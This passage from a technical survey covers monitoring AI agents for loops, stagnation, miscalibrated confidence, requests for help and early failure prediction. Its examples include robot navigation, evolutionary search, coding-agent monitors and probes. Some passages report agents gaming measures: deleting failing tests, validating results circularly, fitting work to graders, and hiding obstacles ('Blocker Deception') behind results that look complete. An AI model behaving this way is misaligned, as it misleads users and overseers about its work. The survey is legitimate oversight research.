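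The comparison with general-purpose AI tools covered the 264 projects that contained candidates. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, also using GPT-5.5, found 50 of the 68 confirmed cases but raised 140 alerts, and it hit a time limit or an error in 75 projects. GPT-5.5 reading the files one at a time found 23 of them. Alerts from these two methods also led the researchers to seven real cases that IAL-Scan had missed. The language-model filter was inconsistent, keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed cases in three runs on the same candidates.

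A confirmed case means that the code allows an endless loop, but the loop may never happen in practice if the model usually gives a usable answer. The scan found confirmed cases in only 0.7% of projects. A firm limit is enough to pass, so the scan would not flag an agent that is allowed 200 steps and spends 190 of them rerunning the same failing test.

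## Measuring progress and detecting stagnation

Stagnation is harder to detect than repetition because detecting it requires knowing how far the agent is from its goal. Some tasks have a good measure of this distance, such as the number of failing tests or the metres left to drive. In others, such as explaining an odd experimental result, nobody can say how much work is left until it is done.

### Level and rate

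The level of progress is the distance left to the goal, and the rate is how fast that distance shrinks. Stagnation is a rate close to zero. Suppose one coding agent had 20 failing tests ten steps ago and now has 12, while another has had 2 failing tests for the last 15 steps. The second agent is closer to its goal but has stagnated, and the first is still improving. A monitor that checked only the level would flag the first agent instead of the second.

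The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier built a theory of emotion on this distinction in 1990. In their theory, one feedback loop compares a person's present state with a goal and acts to reduce the difference, much like the test-operate-test-exit unit. A second loop monitors the first and compares the rate at which the difference is shrinking, which later research calls "velocity", with a rate the person finds acceptable. Progress slower than this standard feels bad and raises doubts about success, while faster progress feels good, however far away the goal is. *Longitudinal Effects of a sit-stand desk intervention*, a trial of adjustable office desks that draws on the theory, explains that people's effort depends on both their distance from a goal and how quickly that distance is shrinking.

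In software, the second loop can be a short formula. If d(t) is the distance from the goal after step t, the rate over the last w steps is

v(t) = (d(t − w) − d(t)) / w

and the monitor raises a flag when v falls below some minimum. The designer has to choose the distance measure, the window w and the minimum rate.

Short-term gains can hide a long-term loss if the monitor's window is too short. Suppose the number of failing tests goes 5, 4, 3, 7, 6, 5, 9, 8, 7, because every third edit breaks more than the previous two repaired. Six of the eight changes are improvements, so a monitor with a window of one step would report progress most of the time. With a window of three steps, every comparison shows the count rising by two. But a longer window makes the monitor slower to react when progress stops.

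The minimum rate is harder to set. Carver and Scheier suggest that people's standards drift towards the rates they achieve. A monitor that adjusted its minimum in this way would eventually stop detecting stagnation, because the minimum would fall along with progress, just as the slow average in the robot's localisation system follows any gradual decline.

### Has the robot moved?

The navigation software Nav2 has a simple progress monitor. The code in *simple_progress_checker.cpp* stores the robot's position and the time as a baseline. When the robot is more than 0.5 metres from the baseline position, the code replaces the baseline with the current position and time. If 10 seconds pass before that happens, the check fails. Nav2 then stops the robot and ends the attempt to follow the path, with the error "Failed to make progress".

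Nav2's *Detailed Behavior Tree Walkthrough* describes what follows. If the error is of a kind that this might fix, the program first clears the local costmap, a map of nearby obstacles, and tries the path once more. An obstacle on the map may no longer be there, for example if it was a person walking past. If the second attempt also fails, the program works through a list of more general remedies and tries to navigate again after each one that it completes:

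1. Clear both the local and the global costmap.
2. Turn on the spot by 1.57 radians, a quarter of a full turn.
3. Wait for 5 seconds.
4. Back up by 0.30 metres.

The program gives up after six retries. In older releases, it could return to the first remedy after the fourth. Nav2's *Kilted to L-turtle*, a guide to changes between releases, explains that the program's position in the list of remedies could stop matching its retry count, so by default it now tries each remedy only once.

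None of this involves the distance to the goal. A robot that drives in circles a metre wide passes every check if it is fast enough, because it keeps getting more than half a metre from its latest baseline. The same controller also calculates the straight-line distance to the goal and the length of the remaining path, but Nav2 only reports these figures to the rest of the system. A test based on them would be stricter but not always fairer, because a robot that has to go around a wall may first have to move away from its goal, and the remaining path can suddenly get longer when the planner detects a closed door.

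The defaults also imply a minimum speed of 0.05 metres per second. In a user forum question, *Configuring the progress checker in Navigation2*, ninamwa (2020) reported that navigation failed when the robot's speed was set too low, because the robot "fails to make progress". A robot that turns on the spot to line up with a shelf has a similar problem, so a variant, Nav2's *PoseProgressChecker*, also accepts a rotation of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) as progress. However, a robot that spins endlessly can then pass the check. These errors are tolerable because the first remedies are mild. A false alarm delays the robot by a few seconds, and its operator can lengthen the time limit.

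### A score that stops improving

Evolutionary algorithms search for good solutions by making random changes and keeping those that help. The simplest kind keeps a single string of n bits. It copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability r/n, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy's score is at least as high. The average number of flipped bits, r, is called the mutation strength and is normally 1.

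Such a search can get stuck at a local optimum, a string that no small change can improve. If the nearest better string differs in m bits, the algorithm has to flip exactly those m bits at once. The search keeps producing new strings as before, but its score no longer rises.

Rajabi and Witt (2020), in *Self-Adjusting Evolutionary Algorithms for Multimodal Optimization*, add a counter u for the number of attempts since the last improvement. The algorithm raises the strength from r to r + 1 and restarts the counter when

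u > 2 (en/r)^r ln(nR)

where e is about 2.718 and R is a safety setting, for which they recommend the number of different scores that are possible, or at least n if this is unknown. After any improvement, both the counter and the strength go back to their starting values.

The threshold is based on how long an improvement would take to find if it existed. To reach a particular string that differs in r bits, the algorithm has to flip those r bits and leave the other n − r alone. The probability of this is (r/n)^r (1 − r/n)^(n−r), which is at least (r/(en))^r, so the average wait is at most (en/r)^r attempts. If the algorithm makes 2 ln(nR) times that many attempts, the chance that it has missed an existing improvement is at most 1/(nR)², so a lack of success by then is strong evidence that there is nothing better at that distance.

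Rajabi and Witt's *Stagnation Detection with Randomized Local Search* (2021) presents a version that flips exactly s bits each time. There are C(n, s) ways to choose s bits out of n, so the threshold becomes C(n, s) ln R, and the chance of a miss is at most 1/R. The table shows both thresholds for strings of 100 bits, with R chosen so that the chance of a miss is at most one in 100 million.

| Strength | Attempts allowed, 2020 version | Attempts allowed, 2021 version |
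|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 340,000 | 91,000 |
| 3 | 13.7 million | 3.0 million |

The algorithm responds to stagnation by making larger changes, which many older methods fail to do. These methods adjust the size of their changes by comparing how often different settings succeed. At a local optimum almost every attempt fails, so they tend to reduce the size to its minimum, which makes escape less likely.

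Rajabi and Witt proved that the expected time to escape a gap of m bits is of the order of (en/m)^m when m is small compared with n. This is about as fast as the same kind of algorithm could be if m were known in advance. Their standard test is the Jump function, on which the score rises with the number of ones until m zeros remain, then falls until all the bits are ones. With 100 bits and a gap of 3, the probabilities above imply that an algorithm with its strength fixed at 1 needs about 2.7 million attempts on average to cross the gap. With stagnation detection it needs about 0.8 million, including those made at strengths that are too low. On problems without local optima, the detector is very unlikely to trigger, so the algorithm behaves as it would without one.

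The simple 2021 version of the method never returns to a lower strength until it finds an improvement, so it may search forever if it misses the right strength by chance. A more robust version repeatedly goes back through the lower strengths. *Stagnation Detection in Highly Multimodal Fitness Landscapes* (2021) adds a memory of the strength that worked last time, which helps when a problem has many similar gaps. *Stagnation Detection Meets Fast Mutation* (2022) points out that when several better solutions lie at the same distance, a larger change would find one quickly, but the algorithm first has to use up its attempts at the lower strengths. Rajabi and Witt also constructed a function on which their detector provably fails to find a useful strength.

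The reasoning behind the threshold also applies to other agents. If each step has a probability p of bringing an improvement, the chance of seeing none in (1/p) ln(1/δ) steps is at most δ. For a coding agent that normally repairs another test in one step out of ten, 30 steps without a repair would happen by chance less than 5% of the time. For an agent that succeeds in one step out of three, 9 steps are enough. In evolutionary search the mutation rule determines p, but for a language-model agent it must be estimated from past runs. It probably also falls during a run, because agents tend to leave the hardest tests until last, so the monitor should allow more steps without an improvement as the run goes on.

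### Phases of a coding task

Many tasks give no score until the end. A coding agent fixing a reported bug, for example, may work for a long time before any test result changes. In such cases, the monitor can check whether the agent is moving through the usual stages of the work.

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, a monitor that assigns the agent's steps to phases: navigation (looking for the faulty code), reproduction (confirming the bug), patching and validation. One of its rules sets a limit of seven consecutive steps in the same phase. Other rules detect repeated actions and skipped phases, such as submitting a patch without testing it.

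To choose the limit, Liu and colleagues measured the longest stretch that each unmonitored run spent in a single phase. This averaged 5.64 steps in successful runs and 7.61 in failed ones. They conclude that a limit of seven "separates normal progress from likely stagnation". But the averages are less than two steps apart, and how well the limit separates the two groups depends on how much individual runs vary.

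If the longest stretches followed bell curves with a standard deviation of one step, the limit would flag 73% of the unsolved runs and 9% of the solved ones, with an AUROC of 0.92. With a standard deviation of three steps, it would flag 58% of the unsolved runs and 33% of the solved ones, with an AUROC of 0.68. The larger standard deviation seems more realistic, because a run with one very long search for the faulty code isn't unusual.

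LivePlan's own alarms suggest a large overlap. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, an agent using the model MiniMax-M2.5 solved 74.2% of the tasks without a monitor. When LivePlan monitored it, the rule for long validation flagged 47.8% of the tasks. The unmonitored agent had failed only 25.8%, so at least 46% of the flagged tasks (22% of all tasks) were ones it had solved without help. Many of these alarms were probably false, though some may have been correct because the monitored run may have been going worse than the earlier one.

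The same limit is also a different share of a run for different agents. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, unmonitored runs averaged 16 steps with DeepSeek-V3 and 75 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so seven steps is almost half of an average run for the first model and less than a tenth for the second. Longer runs are also more likely to contain a long stretch, even when nothing is wrong. Separate limits for each model and phase would probably cause fewer false alarms, but they would require more data.

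Liu and colleagues note that a long search may reflect poor reasoning or a real need to understand code in several places. When a phase lasts too long, LivePlan therefore lets the action go ahead and only adds advice, though it can block an action that skips a phase. Agents solved more tasks with LivePlan than without it, but the phase rule is only one part of the system.

The phase rule can also miss stagnation. An agent that alternates between editing the code and running the tests changes phase at every step, so it never reaches the limit, even if no edit brings it closer to a fix. A list of subgoals, such as "the program reproduces the error" and "the first test passes", would be a better measure because a subgoal counts only once the agent has achieved it. But a person or a model has to write the list for each task, and a wrong list would misdirect the monitor.

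### Learned estimates of progress

Another approach is to train a model on examples to estimate progress. The Q-values in the grid experiment were such estimates, because each predicted how much reward would follow an action. If a task has a single reward of 1 at the end, discounted by γ per step, a state k steps from the goal has a value of γ^k. With γ = 0.9, the value is 0.12 at 20 steps from the goal, 0.35 at 10 steps and 0.81 at 2 steps. If the value stops rising, the agent has stopped getting closer to the goal.

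Without the discount, the value is the probability that the agent will succeed. This helps predict failure but is a poor measure of progress, because it changes only when the agent does better or worse than expected. An agent that starts with a 90% chance of success and works as expected still has a 90% chance halfway through. A monitor for stagnation therefore also needs an estimate of the remaining work.

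A general-purpose model can also judge progress without special training. Sentinel, a robot monitor by Christopher Agia and colleagues, combines this approach with a statistical check. The check compares the overlapping portions of the robot's successive action plans, and large disagreements indicate erratic behaviour. But it can miss a robot that consistently does the wrong thing, such as repeatedly closing its gripper beside a cup. To catch such failures, Sentinel sends a series of camera images to a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, and prompts it to judge whether the robot is making progress on the task. The statistical check is fast enough to run continuously, while the slower model detects failures that need a less urgent response.

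Judgements of an agent's progress can be wrong at an important moment. Liu and colleagues describe a coding agent whose work a second language model reviewed every five steps. At step 10 the agent opened the code at the exact location of the bug. The reviewing model concluded that the agent hadn't found the bug yet and told it to keep exploring, which it did for the next five steps. After step 15 the reviewing model recommended a repair, but the agent had already decided to finish, and it submitted its work without fixing the bug.

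### Plateaus and misleading progress

The reviewing model in that example missed progress that had already happened, but sometimes an agent does useful work before any measure changes. In another of Liu and colleagues' cases, LivePlan flagged an agent at step 14 for spending too long looking through the code. The advice that followed correctly identified all five elements of the repair. The agent began editing, but at step 56 it undid a correct edit that it had decided was wrong, and it submitted an incomplete patch. Without a monitor, the same agent explored until step 24, gathered everything it needed, and then solved the task. Agents vary from run to run, so one pair of runs is not enough to tell whether the early interruption caused the failure, but the unmonitored run shows that the long search wasn't stagnation.

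A measure can also improve without the task getting closer to completion. For example, a coding agent can reduce the number of failing tests to zero by deleting them. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) warns that an agent doing scientific work can similarly raise its score without doing the science. It might validate a result circularly, by checking it against data that already assume the result, or fit its work to whatever the grading program rewards. The answers to the test might also leak into the data the agent uses to build its solution.

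Fei and colleagues studied how agents fail in research by turning published papers into 100 tasks. Each task describes what scientists knew before the paper and what remained unexplained, but leaves out the paper's method and results. The agent has to develop an idea, search the literature, run computations, analyse the results, write a report and review it. Eight agents attempted every task, which produced 800 runs averaging 92 steps. In 30 of the tasks, the agent had a number to improve, such as the best result people had achieved. In the other 70, the environment provided no signal of whether the agent was making progress.

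Experts examined complete runs, including code, data and logs as well as the final reports, and identified 45 recurring patterns of failure. Fei and colleagues then used a language-model agent to label all 800 runs. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, the agent found 80.7% of the failures when it could open the files and run code. A single call to Claude Opus 5, given only the transcript, found 63.5%. Some failures can't be seen in the transcript, for instance when the report describes a method that the agent's logs show it never ran. A progress monitor that reads only the agent's own account would miss such failures too.

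Fei and colleagues conclude that the agents lack a "metacognitive loop", the ability to check their output against their findings, revise what doesn't hold up and question whether their approach was sound. The loop that Anderson and colleagues built into their Q-learner was narrower and responded to changes in reward. An agent that never questions its approach can spend a whole run refining a poor plan, and each refinement may look like progress.

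A stagnation detector of the kind used in evolutionary search wouldn't stop such an agent, because any improvement, however small, resets its counter. Suppose an agent is trying to predict which molecules dissolve in water and raises its accuracy from 71.0% to 71.2%, then to 71.3%, by adjusting the settings of an unsuitable model. The counter never reaches its threshold because the score keeps rising, even if a different model would reach 90%. Requiring a minimum rate of improvement would catch this case, but it would also interrupt an agent that was close to the best possible result and had only small gains left to make. To tell the two cases apart, the monitor needs at least a rough reference for what a better approach could achieve, and the agents had none in the 70 open-ended tasks.

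Fei and colleagues attribute the missing loop to the language models themselves, because the same patterns appeared in all eight agents, including those using Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. But six of the models ran only in Claude Code, one only in Codex and one only in Gemini CLI, so their design can't separate the effect of the model from that of the surrounding program. They also consider their labels for failures of cognitive depth and adaptability less reliable than the others, because these failures are harder for people to agree on. They did not test whether a monitor outside the model could make up for what the agents lacked.

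## Confidence, self-report and asking for help

A monitor outside the agent needs a measure of how much work is left, and many tasks don't provide one. The agent itself may have useful information, which it could share by reporting how sure it is of an answer, rating a task as too hard for it, or asking for help. Such a report is useful only if it differs between cases where the agent is right and cases where it is wrong, and if it changes what happens next. Psychologists have long studied both conditions in people.

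### Judging one's own memory

The feeling of knowing helps people decide whether to search their memory and for how long. Psychologists usually test it with general-knowledge questions. When people can't recall an answer, they rate how likely they are to recognise it in a list, then see the list and choose. If they recognise more of the answers they rated highly than of those they rated low, the feeling carries information about memories they couldn't retrieve.

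A judgement of learning is a forecast, made while studying, of how likely you are to remember something later. For example, a person studying the word pair "ocean – tree" might rate the chance that they will remember "tree" when they see "ocean" the next day. A test the next day shows how accurate the forecast was. People use these forecasts to decide which pairs to study again and when to stop. Janet Metcalfe and Bridgid Finn published evidence in 2008 that the forecasts influence what people choose to study. Overconfident people therefore stop studying too early.

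### A memory failure in CARINA

Caro, Madera-Doval and colleagues, in *The Double Metareasoning Cycle in the CARINA Metacognitive Architecture*, describe CARINA, an artificial agent that monitors its own memory. It has two monitoring cycles that run in parallel, one for reasoning and one for memory. For each operation, such as looking up a concept, it keeps a profile with the start and end times, the inputs, the output and a trace of the steps. Software sensors compare the profile with CARINA's expectations for the operation. If the two differ, CARINA looks for an explanation and recommends another strategy.

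In the test, the agent read what 15 students in Colombia had written in Spanish about problems in their communities. It had to match each answer to one of the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, using a memory of about 300 linked concepts. One answer contained the word "ratero" (thief), which had no link to any goal, so the agent couldn't classify the answer. CARINA detected the failure, traced it to the missing link and recommended a deeper search through synonyms of "ratero". One synonym had a link to goal 16, on peace, justice and strong institutions, and the agent completed the match.

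Caro and colleagues conclude that two cycles work better than one, but they didn't run a version with one cycle for comparison. A simple rule to try synonyms whenever a word has no match would also have solved this case. The failure was easy to detect because the search returned nothing. A language model always produces another token, even when it lacks the knowledge it needs, so its nearest equivalent to an empty search result is low confidence.

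### Calibration and sensitivity

An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. It is sensitive if its confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An agent that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the 30 errors. If it instead reported 99% for every right answer and 95% for every wrong one, it would be badly overconfident, but a threshold of 97% would catch all its errors. A developer can correct poor calibration by rescaling the confidence values, but rescaling can't separate right answers from wrong ones that were given the same confidence.

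Here, AUROC measures sensitivity as the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. But it also depends on how good the agent is at the task, because better evidence about a question makes it easier both to answer and to spot an error. Psychologists use the ratio meta-d′/d′ to separate sensitivity from task performance.

Suppose a model predicts whether programs will pass their tests. It predicts a pass for 84% of the programs that pass and for 16% of those that fail. On a bell curve, 84% corresponds to one standard deviation above the middle and 16% to one below. The distance between them, d′, is therefore 2, while guessing would give 0. The model also marks each prediction as high or low confidence. The table compares the model with ideal judges, who base their confidence on all the evidence behind their answers.

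| Who predicts | d′ | High confidence when right | High confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal judge with good evidence | 2 | 59% | 14% |
| Ideal judge with weaker evidence | 1 | 59% | 36% |
| The model | 2 | 59% | 36% |

The model predicts as well as the judge with good evidence, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only as well as the weaker judge's. Its meta-d′ is therefore 1, and the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means no evidence is lost between the answer and the confidence. The ratio can exceed 1 if the confidence draws on something the answer did not, such as a mistake noticed afterwards.

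In their survey of metacognition in language models, Liu and colleagues report that this ratio and AUROC can rank the same models in opposite orders. They also note that the ratio is hard to apply to open-ended answers, because it assumes a fixed set of choices or an outside judgement of correctness. It would be even harder to apply to a long coding run, which is less like a yes-or-no question.

### Stated confidence and token probabilities

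A language model can state its confidence in words, for example by writing "90% sure". A program can also read confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the probability of the token "B" serves as its confidence. The two figures can differ because the model generates "90% sure" as text, and nothing forces that text to match its token probabilities.

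Stated confidence tends to be coarse. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Dai in which models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and more than 75% of the ratings fell on just three values. A scale from 0 to 20 gave better results. The ratios of meta-d′ to d′ for stated confidence ran from about 0.62 to 0.92. Guoxin Wang and colleagues used token probabilities and obtained ratios of about 0.85 to 1.05. But Wang's group tested small open models on short questions, while Dai tested leading models on long and short tasks, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

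Token probabilities have drawbacks too. Some providers don't supply them, and training a model on human feedback can change how its probabilities relate to its accuracy. Token probabilities are also hard to interpret for free text, because the probability of a sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A long answer therefore gets a lower probability than a short one, even if both are equally likely to be correct.

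### Conflicting results

The studies in Liu and colleagues' survey have conflicting results on how well language models judge themselves. On some tasks, such as predicting the results of American football games, commercial models separated their right answers from their wrong ones better than people did, though these experiments often had fewer than 50 examples. Barkan and colleagues found that leading models could predict better than chance whether they would succeed at a task. Cash and Oppenheimer found that models such as GPT-5, but not the older GPT-4o, could describe about as well as people can how much weight they had given to each factor in a decision.

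Other results are less favourable. In Barkan and colleagues' tests, the predictions didn't improve as the models became more familiar with a task, and reasoning models predicted no better than others. Cash and colleagues found that models were mostly overconfident and, unlike people, had trouble adjusting their confidence to their past performance. Prasad and Nguyen had models debate each other and rate their own chances of winning. The ratings rose during the debate, and both sides could end up highly confident, although only one could win. In Huff and Ulakçı's tests of judgements of learning, GPT models largely failed to predict what they would remember. Liu and colleagues caution that newer models might do better.

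Some of the disagreement comes from differences in tasks and methods. The same model can judge itself well in one subject and poorly in another, and results also depend on how researchers elicit confidence. Better task performance doesn't guarantee better self-judgement. Sha and colleagues found that long reasoning helped models manipulate digits but made their confidence less informative. Larger models tend to judge themselves better, but Liu and colleagues consider the evidence for this limited. A developer would therefore have to measure an agent's sensitivity on the work it will do.

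### Knowing without acting

In most of these studies, a model judges itself but can't act on the judgement. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested both in sixteen models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. The models first answered questions in eight subject areas. An area counted as weak for a model if the model's accuracy there was below its own median.

Wang then asked the models to rate their confidence on questions that combined two areas. Every model's average confidence was above 73%, but none answered more than 54% of these questions correctly. A model that can estimate its success rate in algebra and in geography would still have to estimate its success rate on questions that combine them, and the tested models did this badly.

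In the main experiment, the models worked on 597 simulated agent tasks, each with two parts that required different skills. A model could answer a part itself or defer, for example by using a tool or flagging the part for human review. Wang calculated a confident failure rate, the share of parts in weak areas that the model answered without deferring and got wrong.

| Condition | Confident failure rate |
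|---|---|
| The model receives no scores | 60.0% |
| The model receives its own scores in each area | 60.5% |
| It receives its scores and instructions to act on them | 51.4% |
| An outside program uses the scores to decide what to refer elsewhere | 14.3% |

The scores alone made no difference. The models had the relevant information, so ignorance of their weaknesses can't explain this result. The instructions did produce a statistically significant reduction of about nine percentage points, which contradicts Wang's conclusion that only an outside constraint is effective.

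The fall in confident failures from 60.0% to 14.3% is a 76% reduction. (Wang also gives 62%, which matches a separate pair of estimates, 562 and 214 silent failures per 1,000 tasks.) Much of this reduction follows from the definition, because a part that the program refers elsewhere can't count as a confident failure. Overall success is a fairer measure. It rose from 37.3% to 47.5% when the fallback solved about half of the parts referred to it, and would rise further with a better fallback. The model would have failed 61.3% of the referred tasks. That is close to its overall failure rate in weak areas, as expected, because the program refers questions by subject without separating easy ones from hard ones.

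Some of Wang's other evidence is weaker. The "MIRROR gap" is based on the absolute difference between a model's accuracy in two question formats, so it can't be negative and doesn't involve confidence. Wang nevertheless takes the positive gap for all sixteen models to mean that they are all overconfident. Twenty people who tried the agent tasks had a confident failure rate of zero, but they had also answered nearly all the subject questions correctly, so they had few weaknesses to recognise. The models are now old, and the only leading commercial one was Gemini 2.5 Pro.

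Upreti and colleagues interpret the main result as a case of monitoring without control, Nelson and Narens's term for a meta level that observes but changes nothing. For example, an agent might write that a price list looks outdated, then still use its prices to calculate a quote. A reader would see the warning, but it would not affect the calculation. Upreti and colleagues recommend a separate controller that intervenes when the monitor signals a problem.

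### Rating difficulty before solving

Oh (2025), in *Before you ‹think›, monitor*, tried a more direct link between self-judgement and control. A small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, first rated the difficulty of a school maths problem from 0 to 1, without solving it. The surrounding program turned this rating, d, into settings for the attempt:

token budget = 400 + 400d

temperature = 0.3 + 0.2d

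A problem rated 0.5 for difficulty got 600 tokens and a temperature of 0.4. The model picked one of 20 strategies, solved the problem and scored its solution on four criteria, including whether the calculations were consistent and whether it answered the question. If the average score was below 0.85, the model used these scores to rate the difficulty again and made another attempt, up to three. Low scores were meant to raise the rating, which would give the next attempt more tokens and more varied output.

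On 659 problems, Oh's method got 75.4% right. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own answer, got 68.4%. Self-Verification, in which the model produces several answers and checks them by working backwards, got 67.1%. Oh's method needed fewer attempts than Self-Refine, 1.3 on average compared with 2.0, but took longer, 9.6 seconds per problem compared with 7.0.

The experiment can't show that the difficulty rating caused the improvement, because the method also included the list of strategies, which an earlier project had compiled with the much larger GPT-4, and Oh didn't test the method without the rating. He also ran each method only once. In the final check, the small model scores its own solution, so if it assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, the process stops there. Oh acknowledges that self-verification is unreliable and suggests using a larger model or an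 outside checker for this step.

### When a robot should ask

An agent that can't resolve its uncertainty alone may need to ask someone for help. One that asks too often saves the person little work, and one that asks too rarely makes avoidable mistakes. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for robots that use a language model to plan. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, and the method determines when the robot has to ask.

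In one example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The language model writes four possible actions, labelled A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here". The program then reads the probability the model gives each letter when choosing among them. Each option is now a single token, so the program avoids comparing the probabilities of sentences of different lengths.

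The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose among the remaining options.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a set of past cases with known answers. Suppose there are nine such cases, and the model gave the correct action these probabilities:

0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.10

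For an error rate of 20%, the threshold is the second-lowest value, 0.30. If a new case comes from the same source as the other nine, the probability of its correct action is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It falls below the threshold only if it ranks lowest or second-lowest, which happens 20% of the time. The program keeps the correct action the other 80% of the time.

If the model gives 0.48 to the plastic bowl and 0.41 to the metal one, both pass the threshold and the robot asks for help. If it gives 0.85 to the plastic bowl, the robot goes ahead without asking.

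To set the threshold from N past cases for an error rate ε, the program scores each case as 1 minus the probability of the correct action. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. The threshold is 1 minus that score. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases. They set the threshold slightly lower, which lets more options pass, so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the sets of cases they might have collected.

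The guarantee doesn't require the model's confidence to be calibrated, or even sensitive. If the model often gives the correct action a low probability, the threshold falls, more options pass it and the robot asks more often. Ren and colleagues saw this with GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E regardless of their content. Its plans still met the 85% target, but the robot needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM 2.

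For tasks with several steps, an 85% guarantee at each step would not ensure one for the whole task, since errors add up. KnowNo therefore represents each past task by the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct action at any step. The guarantee from the resulting threshold covers the whole sequence.

### What the guarantee covers

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options, most probable first, until their total probability reaches a chosen level. They tuned the simpler method to produce correct plans about as often as KnowNo, so that the two would differ mainly in how much help they needed. The table also includes a robot that never asks for help.

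| Task | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo asked for help less often than the simpler method, but in the food task it still needed help at some point in 92% of trials. A person who has to stay nearby for almost every trial may not save much time, even though each question takes little effort to answer. Ren and colleagues deliberately made the instructions ambiguous, so a robot with clearer instructions would probably ask less often.

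In the kitchen, the robot chose a correct plan in 87% of tasks but completed only 76%, below the target of 85%. The guarantee covers the choice of action but not failures in carrying it out, such as dropping a bowl. Ren and colleagues also assume that the robot has identified the objects correctly, that the person answers truthfully, and that new tasks resemble the calibration cases. A household that buys unfamiliar appliances might need new calibration cases. Labelling 400 cases took about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and 4 hours for longer ones.

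KnowNo has the robot ask for help when it is uncertain what to do next, but it doesn't detect a lack of progress. If the gripper keeps slipping off the plastic bowl, "pick up the plastic bowl" may remain the only option above the threshold. The robot could then retry indefinitely without asking for help, so it would also need a loop detector.

### Handing over the task

*Agentic Metacognition* proposes a hand-over for such cases. A second agent watches for repeated calls, for runs or tool calls that take unusually long, and for tasks that are too complex, ambiguous or risky for the first agent. Complexity is harder to measure than repetition or time, and the paper gives no rule for it.

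When the second agent detects one of these signs, it stops the run and passes the work to a person, along with the original request, the conversation, any partial results and the state of the task. It also summarizes what the first agent was trying to do and why it couldn't continue. The person can then pick up the work without reconstructing the run. By contrast, a KnowNo robot asks a narrow question and uses the answer to continue the task itself.

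The paper's test provides little evidence that the design works. The agent succeeded in 388 of 512 runs without the monitor and 432 of 517 with it. But the monitor handed over only three runs, one of which succeeded, so hand-overs can't explain the 44 additional successes. The monitored runs also lasted about a tenth of a millisecond on average, which is far too short for a call to a language model. The triggers and the contents of the hand-over are best treated as a design proposal.

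### Obstacles that go unreported

A person can help only if they know something went wrong. An agent that can't find a file may work around the gap and deliver a result that looks complete. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's models, has a page headed "Blocker Deception".

An omission doesn't by itself show that the agent meant to deceive, since a model may also lose track of an early obstacle during a long run. The user is misinformed in either case. The program around the agent already records every tool call that returned an error, so it can add these errors to the final report. The user then learns about a missing file even if the agent doesn't mention it.

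## Predicting that a run will fail

A monitor can learn from past runs to predict failure, without relying on the agent's own report. The developer labels each finished run a success or a failure, for example by whether the agent's code passed the tests. A program then cuts these runs off at early points and trains a classifier to predict each run's label from what happened before the cut. During a new run, the classifier scores the run again after each step.

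The developer doesn't need to define a loop, a measure of progress or an expectation, because the classifier can use any pattern that separates the two groups. The drawback is that nobody may know which pattern it uses.

### How a probe predicts failure

Every token has its own hidden state after each layer of the network, typically a few thousand numbers. The last token of an agent's action is a good place to read them, because its hidden state can draw on all the text before it. A linear probe multiplies each number h by a learned weight w, adds up the results with a constant b, and converts the sum to a probability:

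p(failure) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b))

If there were only three numbers, 0.5, −1.0 and 2.0, with weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.8, and b were −0.6, the sum would be 1.0 and the probability of failure would be 73%. Training adjusts the weights, but not the agent's model, so that failed runs get higher probabilities than successful ones.

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on agents in two text environments. In TextCraft the agent makes an item by following recipes with several stages, and in WebShop it buys a product that matches a request. The agents used three small models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and each combination of model and environment had 800 runs. Each of the first six steps had its own probe, which scored the runs after that step.

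In TextCraft, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B after a single step. In WebShop, they took longer to become accurate. The AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.591 after one step to 0.896 after three, and the probe for Llama-3.2-3B stayed near chance until after the second step. A classifier using only outward signs such as error messages, output length and token probabilities was barely better than chance after one step. It became informative around step three or four, when more than a third of the runs had already finished.

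### Six checkpoints

Ruan and colleagues turned the probes into a series of six checkpoints, each of which can stop the run. A run that would have succeeded has to pass all six, so false alarms add up. If two checkpoints each wrongly stop 2% of such runs, together they stop 2% if both stop the same runs and 4% if they stop different ones.

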